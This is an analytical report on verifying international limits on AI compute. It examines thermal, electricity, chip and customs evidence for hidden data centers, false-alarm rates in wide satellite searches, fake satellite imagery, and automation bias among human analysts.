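Thermal images can also show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures*, published by a company that sells this kind of monitoring, describes a 50-megawatt data center building that was supposed to start up in October 2025. A drone survey found that all the cooling units on the roof were cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running. State A would have trouble flying a drone over State B, but the HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels. The Federation of American Scientists expects these images to be sharp enough to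 show useful detail, but leaves the testing to future research.

Steady heat doesn't distinguish an AI data center from a cold store, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, which also give off heat around the clock. The amount of heat may be more useful. A 10-megawatt cluster can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, while a cold store of that size would normally use well under one megawatt. Satellite measurements that could reliably distinguish one megawatt from ten would therefore rule out most cold stores, but not cryptocurrency mines, which are also full of hot chips.

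### Electricity records

A utility's meter readings show how much power a customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use more during the day than at night, so a data center's flat load stands out.

Cryptocurrency mines have the same kind of load, because their computers also run all the time. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the US Energy Information Administration, which identified 137 mines in the United States with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, and some reach 500. Smelters also run day and night, because stopping can let the metal harden inside the equipment. A utility can easily notice a 10-megawatt load, but it could come from any of these kinds of site.

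More detailed records might distinguish some ordinary sites from a hidden data center. Some cryptocurrency mines switch off for a few hours when electricity is expensive, while a training run would normally continue. Records of a site's other purchases could also help, since a smelter needs ore or scrap and a data center doesn't. But State A would need State B's utilities to hand over the records, and a government that is hiding a cluster has little reason to allow that.

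Some data centers barely appear in utility records because they generate their own power. *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, counts four such data centers built in 18 months, with a combined capacity of 2 gigawatts. These are ordinary commercial projects, so a missing utility record is not suspicious in itself. Analysts can also look for the on-site power equipment. Satellite images commissioned by Cleanview show nearly 60 turbines across xAI's two sites near Memphis.

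Koopmanschap and Barten argue that power records and satellite images are independent sources, so combining them narrows the list of candidates. The argument is good for finding missed sites, since a cluster in an ordinary-looking building may still have an odd electricity load. It is weaker for avoiding false alerts, because sites with heavy cooling usually also use a lot of power, as the cold store does.

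### Chip records and customs data

Monitors could also start by counting chips. Analysts estimate how many AI chips manufacturers have sold, subtract those they can link to known owners, and try to explain the rest. In the count described earlier, Epoch AI linked about 78 percent of the chips to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million with other owners, some of which are small known companies and some of which are unknown.

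Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's separate catalog of data centers covers a smaller share. In November 2025, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted Epoch AI's estimate that the catalog covered 15 percent of the AI compute that chip manufacturers had delivered worldwide. The group now puts its coverage at 45 percent as of November 6, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Most of the remaining compute is probably in ordinary data centers that Epoch AI has not yet studied. The group gives priority to large sites, and says that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

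Customs records show which chips and servers cross a border, when, and who imports them. Analysts can compare one country's reported exports with the other's reported imports. Suppose State C reports sending $500 million of AI servers to State B, but State B records only $380 million arriving. The gap could come from smuggling, from a trader who bought the servers for State B and resold them elsewhere, or from a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. The two customs offices may also have classified the servers differently, since trade statistics often group AI servers with other computers. Import figures usually include freight and insurance, so it would be normal for State B's figure to be slightly higher than State C's.

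At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the missing $120 million would buy about 3,900 chips. Even if all of them were in one hidden building, it would still be too small for satellite monitoring to be reliable.

A gap in the accounts also doesn't show where the missing chips are. The roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think could remain unaccounted for might be in a single cluster, a hundred clusters of 10,000, or 62,500 clusters of 16. They might also be in a distributor's warehouse or a small company's servers. The gap could justify asking State B for an explanation, but it wouldn't give inspectors a site to visit.

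Other purchases may be more useful for locating a building. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and that suppliers' public statements and private records could reveal hidden sites. A delivery note for 20 chillers, for example, would include an address, but the buyer might be a hospital or a cold store.

Company records are weak evidence of a treaty violation, because lawful developers also hide their identities. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* says that developers often operate through opaque holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as they can. If State A treated shell companies as a sign of cheating, it would suspect much of the industry.

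### The detection floor and the proposed caps

Satellites detect cooling equipment, not chips, so the limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is in effect a limit of about 10 megawatts. Epoch AI's figures for four of the largest data centers imply between about 790 and 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or roughly 8,000 to 12,000 for a 10-megawatt site. As chips become more efficient, the same amount of cooling will serve more computing. If new chips did twice as much work per watt, a building just under 10 megawatts could hold about 20,000 H100-equivalents and look the same from above as one with today's chips.

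Only some of the proposed caps are above this floor. Aguirre's ban on large clusters would start well above it, and the ban proposed by Miotti and colleagues would start right at it. Both proposals would also require licenses for clusters far too small for satellites to find reliably. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100s, which is about 1/600 of the floor.

A cluster of just under 10,000 H100s running at half its rated speed would take a little over two days to pass the limit on training runs of 10²⁴ operations proposed by Scher and colleagues, and a little over three weeks to pass the limit of 10²⁵ proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues. It would take more than six years to pass the limit of 10²⁷ in the other two proposals. Satellite images could therefore be a useful safeguard for the 10²⁷ limit but almost useless for the two lower ones.

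Deliberate concealment would make detection even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider underground or disguised buildings on land more likely than underwater data centers.

### Fabricated images

A fake satellite image could also cause a false alert. In March 2026 the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted before-and-after images of what it said was a destroyed American radar site in Qatar. According to The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, researchers found that someone had used AI to alter a 2025 Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. A row of parked cars was in the same position in both pictures, yet the fake got millions of views.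 A fact check by the German broadcaster DW added that Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain, and that genuine satellite images showed damage there. Exposing a fake image doesn't prove that the claim behind it is entirely false.

Fake satellite images are becoming easier to make. On July 30, 2026, Google added a tool to Google Earth that could place invented buildings on real satellite images. IBTimes UK's *Google Earth AI Images Let Users Fake Events on Real Satellite Maps* reported that the investigator Henk van Ess had used it to add a fake nuclear plant to an image of Iran by typing a single sentence. Google removed the tool a day later, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), but other image generators can make similar fakes. Someone who wanted to frame State B could add a row of cooling towers to a picture of one of its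 warehouses, and a classifier might score them as if they were real.

State A could check by photographing the warehouse with its own satellite. Governments without satellites would have to rely on commercial images, which may arrive late. The Decoder's *AI generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that Planet Labs, a large satellite company, lengthened the delay on its sharp images of the Iran region from four days to two weeks. Software that looks for fake images also makes errors. Defense One's *A Better Way to Spot Deep-Faked Satellite Images* describes a University of Washington detector from 2021 that caught 94 percent of fakes but flagged some genuine images, for an overall reliability of 73 percent. A monitor using such a detector might reject a genuine image that would have cleared the warehouse of suspicion.

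### A test that would settle the question

A blind trial would show how well monitors can tell hidden AI data centers from ordinary sites. An independent body would confirm what is inside sites in several countries, then collect images, heat measurements, electricity records and trade data on them. It would give the monitors this data without telling them what each site contains. The monitors would have to set their threshold for an alert before they saw any of the data.

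The trial should include AI data centers of many sizes, especially between 3 and 10 megawatts, where Clymer's sample had none. It should also include cryptocurrency mines, smelters, cold stores, hospitals and ordinary data centers, because these are harder to tell from AI data centers than car parks and farms are. A separate random sample of buildings would show how the system performs in an ordinary search, where most sites are easy to rule out. The organizers should report results for the two sets separately, since a false-positive rate measured only on difficult lookalikes would overstate the rate for the country as a whole.

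Developers should leave some countries out of the software's training data so that it can be tested on them. A classifier that has learned to look for outdoor American substations may do badly where substations are indoors. Famous sites such as Colossus would be poor test cases in any country, because the developers have probably seen them. The monitors should also test each data stream separately before combining them, to find out whether electricity records correct the errors in the images or repeat them.

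To be 95 percent confident that the false-positive rate is below 1 percent, the organizers would need to test about 300 innocent sites without any false alerts. For a rate below 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000. Testing about 30 undisguised AI data centers in each size range, and flagging all of them correctly, would be enough to show a true-positive rate above 90 percent for such sites.

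If monitors could distinguish a 3-megawatt AI cluster from cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers in a country new to the software, there would be a much stronger case that AI-assisted monitoring would reduce false accusations. If they failed even at 30 megawatts, a satellite search could still produce a list of places worth inspecting, but that list would not give a government good reason to accuse anyone.

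## How many false alarms a wide search would produce

A search of a whole country would probably produce hundreds of false alerts for every hidden data center it found, even with very accurate software, because innocent buildings vastly outnumber covert ones. Further checks can remove most of the false alerts, but only if those checks don't make the same mistakes as the software.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

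Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. Applied to alerts, it gives their precision:

precision = (t × b) / (t × b + f × (1 − b))

Here t is the true-positive rate, f is the false-positive rate and b is the base rate. The numerator is the share of all buildings that are covert and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are innocent and flagged.

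Suppose State A's software scores 1,000,000 buildings in State B, and 3 of them contain covert compute. The software flags 95 percent of covert sites and 0.1 percent of innocent ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for hidden data centers. State A should expect:

true alerts = 3 × 0.95 = 2.85

false alerts = 999,997 × 0.001 = about 1,000

The software catches 95 percent of covert sites, but only about 1 alert in 350 is correct, a precision of 2.85 / 1,002.85, or about 0.3 percent.

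Even if State B had no covert sites, the software would produce about 1,000 alerts. Chance would move that number up or down by about 30, so State A could not tell whether State B was cheating by counting alerts.

The result also depends on the base rate of covert sites, which nobody knows. With 30 covert sites instead of 3, precision would rise to almost 3 percent. If State A thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that State B had three covert sites and a 9 in 10 chance that it had none, the average alert would have a 0.03 percent chance of being right.

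Odds make it easier to follow several checks in a row. The initial odds that a given building is covert are 3 to 999,997, or about 1 to 333,000. An alert multiplies those odds by t / f, which is 950 here, meaning the software is 950 times as likely to flag a covert site as an innocent one. An alert is strong evidence by most standards, but it raises the odds only to about 1 to 350, so reaching even odds would take evidence about 350 times stronger.

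### When the second check repeats the first one's mistakes

State A now runs a second check on every flagged building, perhaps using electricity records. The check supports the suspicion at 80 percent of covert sites and 2 percent of innocent ones. If its errors are independent of the software's, about 20 false alerts and 2.3 true ones remain. Precision rises to about 10 percent, which means that about nine in ten of the remaining buildings are still innocent, but State A could investigate all 22 one by one. There is only a 44 percent chance that the software and the second check both flag all three covert sites.

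The 2 percent figure describes innocent buildings in general, but the second check only examines buildings that the software has already flagged. Many of those, like the cold store, will have unusual electricity loads. If the second check wrongly supports the suspicion at 30 percent of the innocent buildings flagged, about 300 false alerts remain and precision is under 1 percent. The check then multiplies the odds that an alert is correct by less than 3, instead of by 40.

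A developer who tested the two checks separately could easily miss this, because the second check would have a 2 percent error rate on a random sample of buildings. The 30 percent rate would appear only when someone tested it on the first check's mistakes.

A third check would help more if it used evidence unrelated to cooling or power. If delivery records wrongly supported the suspicion at 2 percent of the remaining innocent sites and correctly supported it at 80 percent of covert ones, 6 false alerts and 1.8 true ones would remain, for a precision of about 23 percent.

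### Where to set the threshold

State A could also raise the score a building needs to trigger an alert. The table shows three possible settings for the same search, again with illustrative rates.

| Threshold | Covert sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | False alerts | Precision | Chance of missing at least one of three covert sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |
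| Medium | 95% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 100 | 2% | 66% |

The high threshold would produce 99 percent fewer false alerts than the low one, but 98 percent of its alerts would still be false, and it would probably miss a covert site. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, while better software could reduce both.

A search for missile sites in China involved a similar trade-off. For *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020), Cannaday, Davis and colleagues trained software on 101 sites and then searched about 90,000 square kilometers of the southeast coast, which had 16 other known sites. In earlier tests, the software had recognized 99 percent of missile sites and correctly ruled out 99.75 percent of the other images. In the wide search, it found all 16 sites but also flagged 338 places that were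 not missile sites.

The researchers then trained more software to look for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles at each of the 354 locations. They combined the results in several ways:

| Method | Real sites found, out of 16 | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-site detector only | 16 | 338 | 4.5% |
| With parts, best result that kept every site | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| With parts, best overall balance | 15 | 11 | 58% |
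| With parts, fewest false alerts among the top results | 13 | 8 | 62% |

Checking each alert for the parts of a missile site removed almost 90 percent of the false alerts without losing a real site, which is good evidence that a well-chosen second check can work. However, Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations and reported the ones that did best on these 16 sites, so the same methods would probably do somewhat worse in a new region. Data centers are also harder to identify than missile sites, because many ordinary buildings have the same equipment as a data center, while few other places have missile launch pads.

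### Maps of solar farms and chicken sheds

Civilian researchers have searched much larger areas. For *A global inventory of photovoltaic solar energy generating units*, Kruitwagen, Story and colleagues (2021) looked for solar installations across almost half of the Earth's land. They designed the first search to miss as few installations as possible, then used other software to remove false detections, and checked the remaining candidates by hand. They measured precision at each stage in 122 test regions, where they had labeled the solar installations themselves. The ranges in the table are for two satellite systems.

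| Area of installation | Precision after first search | Precision after software filters | Precision after hand checks | Real installations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–1,000 m² | 1–3% | 28% | 96.6% | 4% |
| 1,000–10,000 m² | 2–4% | 42% | 96.0% | 43% |
| 10,000–100,000 m² | 1–8% | 69% | 98.9% | 88% |
| 100,000–1,000,000 m² | 18–20% | 85% | 98.1% | 97% |
| Over 1,000,000 m² | 20–29% | 93% | 97.2% | 94% |

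Software alone worked well for the largest solar installations, but most of its detections below 10,000 square meters were wrong. It labeled greenhouses, chicken sheds, tennis courts and mountain shadows as solar panels. It also did worse in deserts and mountains, so a single worldwide error rate would hide large differences between countries.

Two people checked the candidates by hand in about a week, at roughly 3,000 an hour. In EarthDaily's *How We Mapped the World's Solar Power Plants*, members of the team recall "tens of hours of late-night manual inspection".

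In tests for *Global Renewables Watch*, the later map of solar and wind installations, precision for solar rose from 6.5 to 51 percent after the researchers cleaned the training data, added examples of past mistakes and filtered the results. The software still found only about 20 percent of the solar installations in the test. It did better with wind turbines, where precision rose from 60 to 91 percent and the share of turbines found rose from 71 to 82 percent.

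Searches for livestock farms show how detection software can fail when it is applied to new territory or when the landscape changes. In *Finding 5 billion chickens with human-in-the-loop AI model tuning via Earth Index*, Boyda (2024) used training labels for North Carolina based on aerial images from 2014 to 2016. Few solar farms existed then, so his first model mistook newer ones for rows of chicken sheds. He largely fixed these errors by adding 242 examples to the original 15,655. But when he applied the model to other states, it produced a new wave of false detections on farmland in Arkansas and Georgia, and he had to correct it again.

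The project took Boyda about a week and produced 16,372 detections in six states. In North Carolina, 94 percent of the detections were correct, and the model found 82 percent of the known farms.

These maps have high precision partly because their targets are common. If Boyda's 6 percent error rate held in all six states, his map would contain about 980 wrong detections. Kruitwagen and colleagues listed 68,661 solar installations and put final precision at about 98.6 percent, which would mean about 960 errors. That many errors hardly matter in a list of that size, but they come from places without solar installations, so they would remain even if nearly all the real ones disappeared. With three real sites and 960 errors, the same process would have a precision of 0.3 percent.

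Reviewing each alert would also take longer than it did in the missile search. An earlier version of that search, which Cannaday and colleagues built on, produced about 2,100 candidates, which people reviewed in about 42 minutes, or little more than a second each. They could work that fast because a missile site is easy to recognize in a good image. To rule out a cold store, an analyst may need electricity data, ownership records and delivery records. At four hours per building, 1,000 alerts would take one analyst about two years.

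### Searching every week

Treaty monitors would repeat the search, because a state could move chips into a building that they had already cleared. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each week of a serious false alert, meaning one that passes every check and reaches ministers. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − 0.99⁵² = about 41 percent

Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93 percent. To keep the yearly chance to 1 percent, the weekly chance would have to be about 1 in 5,000.

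False alerts may not be independent from week to week, though. Some errors come from lasting features of a building, such as a cold store's cooling towers. State A could investigate that cold store once and ignore later alerts unless something changed. In the example with 1,000,000 buildings, it would then face about 1,000 false alerts in the first week and far fewer afterward. If the errors instead came from haze or unusual shadows, the system would flag different buildings each week, for a total of about 52,000 false alerts in a year.

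Repeated images can remove many of these temporary errors. Kruitwagen and colleagues compared up to 160 satellite images of each candidate, taken over three years, which reduced mistakes caused by clouds and changing seasons. Repeated images would do little to rule out a lookalike such as a cold store, because the resemblance persists from one image to the next.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if no new chips can reach hidden sites, monitors need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. In practice, monitors would find it hard to stop searching, because the first search might have missed a covert site.

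### How little a small test proves

The earlier estimates of how many innocent sites a blind trial needs come from a simple calculation. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no errors among n innocent sites is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a 5 percent chance of a perfect result is approximately:

f = 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table applies the resulting 95 percent upper bound on the false-positive rate to a search of 1,000,000 buildings.

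| Innocent sites tested, with no errors | Upper bound on the false-positive rate | False alerts the search could still produce |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Showing that the software's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires testing it on about 300,000 sites without a single error. Even at that rate, only about 22 percent of its alerts would be correct if there were three covert sites.

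The missile search shows how uncertain a small test can be. Cannaday and colleagues had only 404 images of places without missile sites for their early tests, so a 99.75 percent success rate meant one error, and the true error rate could have been as high as 1.2 percent. The wide search then scored 19.7 million overlapping image sections. At the tested error rate, it would have flagged about 49,000 sections without missile sites, but only 2,079 sections passed the cutoff, including some that showed real sites. The test overestimated the false alarm rate, perhaps because its site-free images all came from within a few kilometers of missile sites, or because the researchers used a strict cutoff in the search. A test on easy images could just as well underestimate the rate.

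The 3 / n bound also assumes that the tested buildings are a random sample of those in the search, and that someone knows what is inside them. Researchers don't always know which detections are false. *Mapping industrial poultry operations at scale with deep learning and aerial imagery* (2021) gives a precision of 18.84 percent if every detection outside the areas with reliable records counts as an error. Some of those detections were errors, including ones in the desert around San Diego, but others were probably real farms missing from the records. Monitors may not know whether an alert about a suspected data center was false until someone goes inside.

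### Shrinking the pool

A sensible agency would not treat all 1,000,000 buildings alike. It could exclude declared sites and buildings that are too small or have no suitable power supply, then investigate the highest-scoring buildings first. Each step would help, but how much depends on where the false alerts come from.

Suppose State A can narrow the search to 10,000 buildings without losing any of the three covert sites. If the software still flags 0.1 percent of the innocent buildings, it will produce only 10 false alerts, and precision will be about 22 percent. A second, independent check would leave 0.2 false alerts and 2.3 true ones, raising precision to about 92 percent, so most of the optimists' case holds under these conditions.

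But the buildings that State A leaves out would mostly be houses and small shops, which the software would rarely have flagged. The cold stores and factories would stay in the search. If 300 of the original 1,000 false alerts came from the remaining 10,000 buildings, precision would be about 1 percent after the first check and 28 percent after an independent second one. If the second check also mistook 30 percent of these lookalikes for hidden computing sites, 90 false alerts would remain and precision would be about 2.5 percent.

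Narrowing the search can also exclude real sites. Kruitwagen and colleagues searched only within about 7 kilometers of populated land, which halved the area but still covered 99.9 percent of the solar capacity in their validation data. But the owners of those solar farms weren't trying to avoid a search, and a state that knew which buildings monitors ignored could hide its chips there.

Software that recognizes data centers will also flag most ordinary ones, producing a kind of false alert that the worked example leaves out. If it flagged 95 percent of the data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, it would produce about 320 to 1,260 alerts, based on Pilz and Heim's estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite another estimate by Pilz and Heim, of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts. A complete list of declared sites could clear nearly all such alerts at once, but only if states also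 had to declare data centers that do no AI work. Inspectors would still need a way to confirm that an ordinary data center was not secretly running AI.

The list would also need accurate locations. Hoque, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *CAFOSat*, compiled official and academic records of American livestock farms and found that many coordinates were imprecise, with some pointing to the middle of a property or to an access road instead of the farm buildings. They had people check 3,286 images that software had identified as pig or poultry farms before using them for training. A similar mistake in a treaty declaration could make a declared data center look like a hidden one.

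Ranking can save analysts a lot of time. In the missile search, the best ranking put the average real site 16th on the list of 354 candidates. Since there were 16 real sites, a perfect ranking would have put them at an average of 8.5. The average real site had seven or eight false candidates above it, about 2 percent of all the false ones. An equally good ranking in State B would put about 22 of the 1,000 false alerts above the average covert site.

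Even in a compliant state, some building would be at the top of the list, and it would be innocent. The highest scores may go to the innocent buildings that look most like hidden computing sites. *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* (2025) describes a search for bio-digesters, which turn organic waste into gas. They resemble oil storage areas and farm buildings, so the researchers checked the most confident detections by hand to find false ones, and used 100 of these at a time to retrain the software. State A could improve its software in the same way, but it would first have to find out which alerts were false. This may require inspecting windowless buildings, whereas analysts can often recognize an oil tank in a photograph.

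### The rates to measure

Monitors could measure the false-positive rate without inspecting hundreds of thousands of buildings. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) tested a methane detector on 20,000 satellite scenes in which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory expected few methane plumes. After the researchers set aside faint plumes that were plausibly real, 1,158 unconfirmed detections remained. They treat this as an upper limit on false positives, since some of the detections may have been real plumes that nobody had recorded.

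State A could use the same method when it tests the software on its own territory. If it ran the software on 1,000,000 buildings there, it would need to inspect only the flagged ones to count the false alerts. It should repeat the search over several months to see how many new buildings the software flags each time. The false-alert rate could still be different in State B.

The test should then run the later checks on the buildings the software wrongly flagged. In the worked example, reaching 50 percent precision would mean leaving only about two innocent buildings in a million under suspicion while still catching 76 percent of covert sites. The software wrongly flags about 1,000 buildings, so the later checks would have to clear all but two or three of them. Disguised test sites would show whether the checks could do this without also clearing real clusters. If 300 of the 1,000 innocent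 buildings still looked suspicious after every remote check, State A would need to get inspectors inside buildings in State B before it could make a credible accusation.

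## Whether analysts correct the machine or defer to it

Analysts would probably catch most false alerts, but the evidence comes from people doing different jobs with more reliable advice. In experiments, people reject most of a machine's wrong advice, and those with relevant training seem to reject more. However, a wrong alert still makes them more likely to see something that isn't there. In the two sets of experiments most relevant to treaty monitoring, between a fifth and a half of the machine's recommendations were right, compared with only about 1 alert in 350 in the worked example of a wide search.

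### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. An analyst would make this error by accepting the alert about the cold store without looking for delivery records. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. The same analyst might skip a low-scoring warehouse even though its chillers are plainly visible in the image.

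Errors of commission lead most directly to false accusations. Errors of omission lead most directly to missed violations, but they can also hurt an innocent state. If a language model summarizes the file on the cold store and leaves out the refrigerated trucks, an analyst who relies on the summary won't know about a reason to clear the building of suspicion.

The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. An analyst who distrusts the software may ignore a correct alert. She may also ignore a correct low score for a building she already suspects, so aversion can lead to false accusations too.

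Both mistakes have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile system, and a habit of leaving it on its automated settings, helped cause three deaths. The crew that shot down Iran Air 655 in 1988 had rejected their combat system's correct identification of a civilian airliner, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

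### The aircraft experiments

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to test how people respond to advice. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

After most answers, participants saw a recommendation from a supposed teammate and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

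Participants switched to the advice they were given 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people who knew somewhat more, then fell to 16 percent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. However, they counted switches toward both right and wrong advice, so a low rate could reflect either good judgment or stubbornness.

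Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. This time they also examined whether people followed right or wrong advice. For this analysis they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

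| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice, overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched after advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched after advice from a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
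| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice, share of easier trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

(The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, but the ratio between the groups is similar.)

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures understate how often each group followed wrong advice, because the totals appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues modeled only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Reviewers would endorse 83 of 1,000 false alerts at the cadets' rate and 182 at the public's.

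The 44 percent figure probably overstates how often cadets rejected good advice. It counts every trial in which the AI was right and the cadet didn't switch, and in many of those the cadet may have been right already. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 easier trials, and their first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, the AI would have contradicted a wrong answer about 59 times. The cadets would have accepted about 29 of those corrections. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

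The cadets switched almost twice as often when they thought the adviser had been extensively tested, even though the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right than the other one. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and relying on such labels would be sensible if they were accurate. Analysts in State A could similarly place too much trust in software that passed its tests in a different country.

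It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI, so skill at the task doesn't fully explain it. They suspect that military training helped but can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots were in wide use. Kahn and colleagues argue that this timing matters little because recognizing an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part.

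The participants were cadets rather than intelligence analysts, and judging an aircraft in seconds is very different from investigating a building for hours. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, because participants who got no recommendation had no chance to change their answers.

### Experts at their own work

Experts seem less prone to automation bias when the task resembles their job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks that fit their work. Many of the others tested online workers on questions they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and some of these workers may have been in a hurry. This is encouraging for a treaty monitor that employs experienced imagery analysts.

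Soldiers may even trust a machine too little. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of an AI targeting system. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause a lot of collateral damage. Officials might be just as careful about accusing an innocent state, or less careful if they most fear failing to report a hidden cluster.

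Effort also affects whether people correct a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as coming from an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. Endorsing the alert about the cold store might take one click, while clearing it could take four hours. An agency could reduce this imbalance by requiring as much written evidence for endorsing an alert as for dismissing one.

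Analysts may also defer because their employer tells them to. Kahn and colleagues point out that operating procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

### When nearly every alert is false

People who hear many false alarms tend to trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the cry wolf phenomenon and traces it to designers who set the alarm threshold very low to avoid missing dangerous events.

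Only 10 to 20 percent of clinical alarms require action, according to *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, which warns that hospital staff come to assume that any given alarm is harmless. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a survey in which 93 percent of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Similarly, shop staff responded to only 18 percent of 4,000 anti-theft alarms in research cited by *A systematic review of tagging as a method to reduce theft*.

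These alarms were far more reliable than the alerts in the worked example. But a hospital alarm interrupts someone who is doing something else, while reviewing alerts would be the analyst's main job. People may also ignore warnings for reasons other than false alarms. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored road-hazard warnings whether or not the warnings were reliable.

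Alarm fatigue would make some false accusations less likely, because an analyst who ignores an alert doesn't pass it on. But the building would stay flagged in the database, where an official who later wanted evidence against State B could find it.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, ran four experiments that are more like a treaty search. They asked 152 people, none of them medical experts, to look for cancer in 300 breast X-rays each. Only 30 of the images contained a cancer, which the researchers had added. A simulated detection system flagged 110 images, 20 of them correctly, a precision of 18 percent. Participants knew that the system could be wrong but not how often.

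More than four in five flags were wrong, but participants still showed both forms of automation bias. They reported cancer more often in healthy X-rays with a flag than in healthy ones without. They also missed more cancers when the system hadn't flagged them, although one of the four experiments showed the reverse.

Yet the participants also corrected many of the system's mistakes. On average, 61 to 68 percent of their cancer reports were correct, compared with 18 percent of the system's flags. This is good evidence that human review can improve a poor list of alerts. Reviewing a list of suspected data centers would be harder, because the cancers were visible in the X-rays, while a photograph of cooling towers doesn't show what they are cooling.

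### Searching for something that is hardly ever there

People miss more targets when the targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* that when only 1 percent of images contained a breast cancer, readers missed some cancers that were found when half of the images contained one.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became much more reluctant to say they had found one, but their ability to distinguish a target from everything else did not reliably change. In studies the paper cites, miss rates rose from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent when targets were rare. The paper found no significant difference between professionals and novices, so experience may not protect analysts from this effect.

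Cancer screening is a fair comparison for the rarity of true alerts. In the worked example, 0.3 percent of alerts were correct, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 0.115 percent. Caruso and colleagues analyzed experiments that mostly used rates of 2 to 5 percent, with few below 1 percent. They also found signs that small studies exaggerate the effect.

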